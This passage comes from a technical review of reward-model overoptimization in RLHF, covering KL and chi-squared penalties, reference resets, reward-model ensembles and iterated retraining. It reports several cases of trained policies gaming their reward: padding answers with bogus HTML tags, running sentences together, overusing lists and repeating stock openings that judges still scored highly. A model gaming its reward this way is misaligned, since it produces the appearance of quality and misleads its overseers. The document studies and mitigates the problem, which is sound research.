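which means that very high scores become rare more slowly than under any exponential decay. In that case, for any target reward and any KL budget above zero, some policy exceeds the target within the budget. If true quality is light-tailed, these policies end up no better than the initial one as the budget shrinks.

The proof uses a policy that raises the total probability of all responses scoring above a threshold t. Suppose scores average 0 and the new probability is 10/t, which adds at least about 10 points to the average reward. If the original probability was 1/t³, then at t = 1,000 the policy raises it from one in a billion to one in a hundred, which takes a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. At t = 1,000,000, the same 10-point gain takes 0.0003 nats. If the original probability was instead e^(−t), which is not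 heavy-tailed, the KL divergence would stay near 10 nats at both thresholds.

Kwa and colleagues checked for heavy tails in two real reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling, which has 7 billion. The smaller model's scores on 30,000 sequences of random tokens looked roughly normally distributed, and so did Starling's on 16,000 sequences generated by a Llama chat model. It was unclear whether Starling's scores on random tokens were heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues also searched directly for token sequences that Starling would overrate. Producing the best of these 1% of the time would require about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03 points. A stronger search might find sequences that Starling overrates more, and two models are a small sample, but nothing they found suggests that heavy tails explain the overoptimization seen so far.

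Light tails alone don't make optimization safe. Kwa and colleagues proved that gold reward grows without bound as λ falls to 0 if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit. Overoptimization does occur, so if the errors are light-tailed, they probably depend on quality. In one of their examples, all the errors are on responses of middling quality, so the highest scores go to middling responses. The error in the three-response case above also depends on quality, since it affects only the worst response.

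### A steeper penalty

KL divergence is vulnerable to heavy tails because making a very rare response common costs so little. Turning a one-in-a-million response into half of all output costs 6.2 nats, and doing the same with a one-in-a-billion response costs only 9.7. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, recommend the chi-squared divergence instead:

$$\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{init}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{init}}(y \mid x)} - 1\right]$$

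χ² divergence averages the probability ratio itself, whereas KL averages its logarithm. The penalty is the square root of χ², which is 500 for the one-in-a-million response and about 15,800 for the one-in-a-billion response.

The square root comes from a guarantee they proved. Let ρ be the correlation between proxy and gold reward across the initial policy's responses, and measure the gain in each reward in standard deviations under that policy. If ρ is positive, then

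$$\text{gold gain} \;\geq\; \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

For example, if ρ = 0.8 and χ² = 1, gold reward must have improved whenever the proxy gain is above 0.6 standard deviations. The proxy gain can never exceed √χ² standard deviations, so the heavy-tail construction fails under this penalty as long as the scores have finite variance.

Their RLHF experiment used a larger reward model as the gold standard. The initial policy scored 16.37, and a policy trained without a penalty scored 9.16. The best KL penalty gave a median of 16.81 over five seeds, and the best chi-squared penalty gave 16.94. That difference is about half the standard deviation between seeds under the KL penalty (0.27), so it is weak evidence that the chi-squared penalty gives better quality. The evidence that it gives more consistent results is stronger, because its standard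 deviation was only 0.07.

### Why some reasoning recipes dropped the penalty

Developers often train reasoning models on problems whose final answers a program can check. GRPO, the algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1, originally included a KL penalty, but several later recipes omit it. Ackermann and colleagues cite the GLM-4.5 and Olmo recipes as examples, and note that the Kimi team kept the penalty for stability. Those who remove the penalty usually argue that it is too conservative for long chains of reasoning, according to *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

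This argument doesn't carry over to learned rewards. A program that compares a final answer with the known one is as accurate on strange responses as on familiar ones, so there is less reason to keep the policy near the initial one. The optimal policy also stays much closer to the initial one. If correct responses get a reward of 1 and all others 0, π\* raises the probability of every correct response by the same factor, and as λ approaches 0 it becomes the initial policy restricted to its correct responses. For an initial policy that succeeds 10% of the time, the KL divergence of that limit from the initial policy is only log 10, or 2.3 nats, and every decrease in λ increases the share of correct answers. The penalty still helps to preserve variety, because without it a policy that repeats one correct solution gets the same reward as one that produces many.

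Ackermann and colleagues tested both kinds of reward on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. The reward came from either a rule that checked the answer and its format, or a 1.5-billion-parameter language model that saw the correct answer and rated the correctness of each response from 1 to 5. The table gives accuracy on test problems.

| | Rule, 0.5B policy | Rule, 1.5B policy | Model as judge, 0.5B policy | Model as judge, 1.5B policy |
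|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularization | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

With the rule, the penalty held back the smaller policy and hardly affected the larger one. With the judge, the larger policy lost nearly all its ability unless something restrained it, and the smaller policy learned to exploit the judge with unnecessary brackets and made-up HTML tags. The judge was a learned scorer that a policy could exploit in the same way as a reward model trained on comparisons.

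### Moving the reference and avoiding sharp peaks

The same paper compares a fixed penalty with periodic reference resets, in which the current policy becomes the new reference for the KL penalty. Each round multiplies the optimal policy by exp(r/λ), so after i rounds the optimum is the same as for a single penalty of λ/i. If only the optimum mattered, a weaker penalty would work as well as resets.

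In summarization experiments with a gold reward model, lowering λ never matched the resets for a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. The model's win rate against reference summaries was 78.1% with resets and 62.2% with a tuned fixed penalty. Resets also helped two of the three other models and made almost no difference to the third (82.0% against 82.5%).

Ackermann and colleagues attribute the benefit to the flatness of the reward. After each reset, the gradient of the reward with respect to the policy's parameters spiked, then shrank as the reward leveled off. As the gradient shrank, the reward model became more accurate on the policy's current responses. They argue that true quality changes gradually between similar responses, so a sharp peak in the proxy reward is probably an error.

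Gradient regularization subtracts a multiple of the squared size of the gradient from the training objective, which directly favors flat regions. In the instruction-following experiment, it had the highest win rate at every model size, including 59.2% for the 3-billion-parameter model. Resets reached 49.2% for that model, less than the fixed penalty. The theory assumes continuous actions, whereas text consists of discrete tokens. The method also doesn't protect against errors that are broad and flat, and a general preference for longer answers may well be one.

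Another option with a learned reward is to drop the penalty and correct the reward instead. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) assumes that the proxy reward may be wrong by a limited amount. Its method minimizes the most that the trained policy could fall short of the best policy for the true reward. The method's peak gold reward was 1.43, compared with 1.27 for GRPO and 1.20 for PPO. Wang, Liu and Blanchet still used KL divergence to decide how much reward error to allow for.

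### Signs that λ is too low or too high

A rising penalized reward does not show that λ is right, because training maximizes that reward. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) reproduced Stiennon and colleagues' summarization work with λ = 0.05. Two of its runs with 1-billion-parameter models reached KL divergences of about 50 and 85 nats. These runs had higher penalized rewards, yet a GPT judge preferred their summaries to the human-written ones less than 20% of the time. Some of the summaries ran whole sentences together without spaces. At λ = 0.05, the penalty for a divergence of 85 nats is only 4.25 points, so moving that far increases the penalized reward whenever the reward model overrates the result by more than that. With the same λ, the best 6.9-billion-parameter model won nearly 80% of its comparisons.

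A divergence that keeps climbing or differs widely between seeds therefore suggests that λ is too low. Stock phrases that recur across unrelated prompts also suggest this, as does a win rate under an independent judge that falls while the proxy reward rises. The size of the gradient may give a warning without new labels. In Ackermann and colleagues' unregularized runs with a model as judge, the gradient grew as true accuracy collapsed, though they caution that it could mislead if the reward model's errors are flat.

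When λ is too high, the divergence stays near zero, the proxy reward barely rises and the responses closely resemble the initial policy's. A weak reward model or a short run can have similar effects, so a better test is to train again with a smaller λ and have an independent judge compare the two policies. If the judge prefers the new one, the old λ was too high. Gold reward can collapse between neighboring values of λ, so it is safer to lower λ in small steps. It is also safer to wait until the divergence levels off before comparing the policies, because a short run at a dangerously low λ may end before the policy learns to exploit the reward model.

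## Making the reward model harder to exploit: ensembles and fresh comparisons

A KL penalty limits how far the policy can move from its starting point but doesn't correct the reward model's errors. Developers can also address those errors by combining several reward models that make different mistakes or by collecting new comparisons of the policy's recent outputs. The type of reward model also affects how easily the policy can exploit it.

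### Three ways to combine five scores

Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on identical comparisons. Only the random seed differed, which changed the starting values of the output layer and the order of the training data. They tried three rules for turning the scores r₁ to r_k into a single reward:

$$R_{\text{mean}} = \bar r = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i r_i, \qquad R_{\min} = \min_i r_i, \qquad R_{\text{var}} = \bar r - w\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_i (r_i - \bar r)^2$$

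The minimum and the variance rule are conservative, because both give a lower reward when the reward models disagree. The weight w sets how much the disagreement costs. Here is an illustrative case with w = 0.5:

| Response | Five scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0, 2.0 | 2.00 | 1.9 | 2.00 |
| B | 5, 1, 1, 2, 1.5 | 2.10 | 1.0 | 0.98 |
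| C | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4.00 | 4.0 | 4.00 |

B has a higher mean than A because its single score of 5 makes up for four low ones. Both conservative rules rank A higher. But suppose C is a bad response that all five reward models overrate. It ranks first under every rule, and the variance rule subtracts nothing because all five scores are the same.

Taking the minimum also requires the models' scores to be on a common scale, which training on comparisons doesn't ensure. If one of the five models scores everything 3 points lower, the minimum will usually be that model's score. Such an offset doesn't affect how the mean ranks responses, because it shifts the mean equally for every response to the prompt. Eisenstein and colleagues reduced these offsets by adding a small term to the training loss that pulls the two scores in each comparison toward a sum of zero.

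### Results with simulated preferences

In their main experiments, Coste and colleagues used 44-million-parameter reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. They ran best-of-n sampling up to n = 12,500, a KL divergence of about 8.4 nats, both with clean labels and with 25% of the labels flipped to imitate disagreement among human labelers.

Ensembles raised the final gold score over that of the average single reward model by up to about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with flipped labels (the abstract gives 70%). With flipped labels, optimizing the ensemble's mean score still led to overoptimization, but optimizing the minimum or using the variance rule did not.

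These percentages overstate the importance of the difference between the rules. With noisy labels, the ensemble's chosen response beat a single reward model's on 57.8% of prompts under the mean, 58.3% under the minimum and 58.2% under the variance rule. By this measure, nearly all of the benefit in best-of-n came from having five reward models, and hardly any from combining their scores conservatively.

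Conservatism mattered more in PPO. With reward models of 7 million parameters, the policy trained on the mean won 50.8% of its comparisons with single-model policies, compared with 57.9% for the minimum and 59.0% for the variance rule. Without a KL penalty, the conservative rules reduced overoptimization but didn't remove it. With these rules, a small penalty of λ = 0.01 prevented it, and the gold reward didn't fall even when training was extended from 3,000 steps to 10,000. A single reward model needed λ = 0.2 to avoid overoptimization, and a penalty that large lowered its performance considerably.

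With noisy labels, the variance among the five reward models' scores grew about 2.5 times over a PPO run that optimized their mean, but by only about 20% when the reward included a variance penalty with w = 0.1. Without the penalty, the policy was apparently drifting toward responses that only some of the five models scored too highly. Four reward models did about as well as five, but three did noticeably worse.

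The paper's sample answers also contain errors that the ensembles didn't prevent. When asked for the airport closest to Seattle, the policy trained on a single reward model names the right one but keeps repeating that it is a major hub. The policies trained with conservative ensembles avoid the repetition, but one puts the airport 43 miles away and another puts it about 70 miles east of the city, when it is about 14 miles south of downtown. Reward models this small probably can't detect a wrong distance, so combining five of them wouldn't help.

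### Results with human preferences

Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less favorable conclusion. Two of their three tasks used human preferences, one between summaries of Reddit posts and the other between an assistant's replies. The third rewarded summaries for factual consistency with an article. They pretrained Google's T5 language model from scratch five times at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. They then fine-tuned each of these models five times per task, which gave 25 reward models for every task and size. They could then compare ensembles whose members differ in pretraining with ensembles whose members, like those of Coste and colleagues, differ only in fine-tuning.

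Ensembles helped more when their members differed in pretraining, not only in fine-tuning. In best-of-64 summarization with the largest reward models, the summary picked by a single reward model beat the initial policy's summary 85.3% of the time on average, as judged by a still larger reward model. This rose to 87.3% with an ensemble of five reward models that shared a pretraining but were fine-tuned separately, and to 90% with five that were pretrained separately. Both ensembles used the mean of their members' scores, which usually worked at least as well as the conservative rules. Separate pretraining probably helped more because reward models with a common pretraining make similar mistakes. When choosing the best of 16 summaries, two reward models chose the same one 57% of the time if they shared a pretraining and 40% if they didn't.

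The limits were clearer with reinforcement learning. The table gives the larger reward model's average score on the assistant task for policies trained against the smallest reward models.

| | λ = 0.05 | λ = 0.025 |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 1.03 | −0.35 |
| Mean of five fine-tunings | 1.50 | 0.04 |
| Mean of five pretrainings | 1.75 | 1.22 |

All three fell when the penalty was halved, though the ensemble with varied pretraining fell much less, and not at all when its members were larger.

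Eisenstein and colleagues then examined the policies' outputs. In the assistant data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected replies were lists. After training against an ensemble whose members had different pretraining, about 50% of the policy's replies were lists. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the posts, while summaries from policies trained for factual consistency became shorter and left out numbers. The individual reward models all rewarded the same habits, so their scores did not reveal the problem. Ensembles tend to estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad examples but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

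### Why the two studies disagree

Coste and colleagues used the less diverse kind of ensemble, so diversity can't explain their better results. A more likely explanation is that the studies differed in what they could detect. In the Coste study, the gold model both produced the training labels and scored the policies. If it overrates long answers or lists, the proxies learn to do the same, and a policy that exploits this appears to improve. Human labels and direct measurements of length and format reveal the same habits as errors. Eisenstein and colleagues also found more reward hacking when the judge was a separate language model that had never seen the preference data than when it was the large reward model trained on that data.

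The two studies also differed in how they trained policies. Coste and colleagues tracked gold reward throughout each run, whereas Eisenstein and colleagues trained roughly to convergence at each λ, which gives a policy more time to learn to exploit the reward model. The results are compatible if ensembles remove errors from chance differences between reward models but not errors from shared data and pretraining.

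A standard formula shows how quickly shared errors limit the benefit. If each reward model's error has variance s² and any two errors have correlation ρ, the average of k reward models has error variance

$$s^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}\right)$$

At ρ = 0.5, averaging five reward models reduces the variance to 60% of its original value, and adding more can't bring it below 50%. Even this reduction is probably optimistic, because the calculation describes typical responses and a policy searches for unusual ones. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) analyzes averaging in terms of covariance but doesn't claim that covariance fully describes such a search.

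*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a model on grade-school math, with several language models judging its solutions. Using several judges made the reward smoother, but accuracy still collapsed late in training while the reward kept rising. The model had learned faulty patterns of reasoning that most of the judges endorsed.

Ensembles also take more compute, since every member has to score every response. In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2026) get some of the variety within one reward model by training eight copies of its feed-forward layers and then averaging them into a single set. In PPO, versions of this merged model generally kept gold scores higher than four-member ensembles did under all three rules. Gold scores also declined after their peak, but by much less than with an ordinary reward model.

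### How much to subtract for disagreement

The variance rule needs a value for w. Coste and colleagues treated w as a free setting and found that most reasonable values worked. They used 0.5 for their main results and 0.1 in one of their PPO analyses. In *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) instead derive w = 1/(2λ) from the KL penalty.

They treat the true reward of a response as uncertain, with a distribution p that an ensemble can approximate. An imaginary adversary may replace p with a worse distribution Q, at a price of λ for each nat of divergence between Q and p. The reward that survives the adversary's best attack is

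$$\tilde r = -\lambda \log \mathbb{E}_{p}\left[e^{-r/\lambda}\right]$$

If p is normal with variance σ², the adversary incurs a penalty of λδ²/(2σ²) for lowering the average by δ. The best attack is δ = σ²/λ. With the penalty included, the result is the mean minus σ²/(2λ), which is the variance rule with w = 1/(2λ). The general formula also gives the other two rules. It reduces to the mean when λ is very large, because any change is too heavily penalized, and becomes the minimum as λ approaches 0.

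The derived weight is very different from the weights that worked in practice. At λ = 0.01 it is w = 50, 100 times the 0.5 that Coste and colleagues used. A difference in score scale can't explain this, because rescaling the scores leaves the product of w and λ unchanged.

With w = 50, the variance version gives Response B from the earlier example a reward of about −110, although no reward model scored it below 1. The exact formula gives 1.01, almost the same as the minimum. Hahami and colleagues acknowledge that the variance version is too pessimistic at small λ, but they recommend it as a default because a handful of reward models is too few to estimate the finer shape of p. However, a variance estimate from five reward models is also poor, with a typical relative error of about 71%.

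The derivation also depends on two choices. Hahami and colleagues set the adversary's penalty equal to the KL penalty for simplicity, though the two could differ. They also assume an adversary, and when they start from Bayesian inference instead, uncertainty raises the reward rather than lowering it. The argument for subtracting anything therefore depends on choosing to guard against the worst case, and 1/(2λ) is at best a starting point for runs with a large λ.

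### Retraining on fresh comparisons

Combining reward models' scores, by any rule, cannot add information about responses that nobody compared. In iterated RLHF, developers sample pairs of responses from the current policy, collect preferences between them, train a new reward model and optimize the policy again. Anthropic has used this approach for Claude and Meta for Llama, according to *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025).

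Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement learning law to predict the benefit. Suppose the policy travels a total distance d, the square root of its KL divergence, in k equal rounds with a new reward model for each. One round contributes (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), and k of them add up to

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k)$$

Covering a distance d in k rounds instead of one raises the gold reward by βd log k. The illustrative curve with α = 1 and β = 0.4 peaked at d = 4.48 with a gold reward of 1.79. Covering the same distance in four rounds would raise the reward to 4.28.

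The prediction assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. It also can't hold for large k, because log k grows without limit and retraining can't produce unlimited reward at a fixed distance. As k grows, each round covers a shorter distance, and the law probably fails near d = 0. Gao and colleagues say the result can hold only up to some maximum k, which they did not determine.

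Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested four rounds of RLHF with a 410-million-parameter policy, 1,000 new comparisons per round and the same gold model as Coste and colleagues. After one round, gold reward fell below its starting level once the policy was more than about 200 nats from the initial policy. After four rounds, it stayed positive even at that distance if each round restarted from the initial policy. Training the reward model on comparisons from all rounds worked best. Most of the improvement came within three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth.

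With pooling, the last reward model is trained on four times as much data as the first, which may explain part of its advantage. But a reward model trained only on the latest 1,000 comparisons, no more than in the first round, also prevented the collapse. Fresh comparisons therefore help even without additional data, presumably because they include the exploits that the previous policy found.

When each round continued from the previous round's policy, the policy overoptimized in the second round and never recovered, and its average gold reward did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. The formula describes this arrangement, but the experiment wasn't a fair test of it. The formula's rounds are short, while Wolf and colleagues ran 6,000 PPO steps in each, long enough to overoptimize. Developers who want to build on the previous policy need to stop each round before the gold reward falls,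 and restarting is safer if they can't measure that reward.

Wolf and colleagues also combined the reward models from different rounds into an ensemble. With 70-million-parameter reward models, using the mean score was hardly better than using the latest reward model alone. With 160 million parameters, using either the mean or the minimum score worked almost as well as pooling the data.

The simulation's comparisons cost almost nothing, whereas human ones are slow and expensive to collect. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reuses the old comparisons instead of collecting new ones. It retrains the reward model partway through a run, giving more weight to responses that the current policy is likely to write. This corrects for the shift in distribution, and the method reached a higher final reward than standard PPO. However, reweighting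 can't do much about responses that never appeared in the old data.

### Accurate judges can be worse trainers

A reward model can also be a language model that reads two responses and writes a verdict, either directly or after reasoning about them. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compares these two kinds of judge on creative writing. The gold model was a 32-billion-parameter judge trained on Reddit votes for stories. Smaller judges learned from its labels and were then used to train policies with online DPO, in which the policy writes two new stories and the judge picks one.

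At every size, judges that reasoned before answering were more accurate on a fixed set of human-written stories. But in seven of eight matched settings, policies trained with judges that answered directly reached a higher peak rating from the gold model. The average difference was 126 Elo points, or a win rate of about 67%. Policies trained with reasoning judges also had larger drops in gold rating after their peak, averaging 130 points compared with 60. In one run with a 4-billion-parameter policy and a reasoning judge of the same size, the judge's rating of the policy rose from 1,808 to 1,972 between steps 320 and 460, while the gold rating fell from 803 to 501.

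A judge could become more accurate during training but produce a worse policy. One reasoning judge's accuracy rose from 79.2% after 250 training steps to 82.3% after 300, but the 250-step version produced the better policy. Larger judges generally produced better policies, though, even when the judge was already larger than the policy.

Policies can also exploit judges that answer directly, without reasoning. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), all the policies trained with such judges, which had 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, ended in severe reward hacking. Larger judges delayed the problem and allowed a higher peak gold score. The gold judge in that study was gpt-oss-120b, a reasoning model, whereas the gold model of Raychev and colleagues answered directly and came from the same Qwen3 family as the judges it was ranking. Their gold model may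 therefore have favored policies trained by judges like itself.

There are other reasons for caution about the October result. The reasoning judges were trained by reinforcement learning and the direct-answer judges by supervised fine-tuning, so reasoning may not be the cause. The intervals for the difference in peak rating excluded zero in only five of the eight settings, and they don't account for variation between training runs. When Raychev and colleagues had a different language model compare the best policies from two of the settings, it chose the stories from the direct-answer side in 42 of 80 cases, which is too close to an even split to be conclusive. In one of those settings, 94% of the stories from the policy trained with the direct-answer judge opened with the same line, yet the gold model rated them highly.
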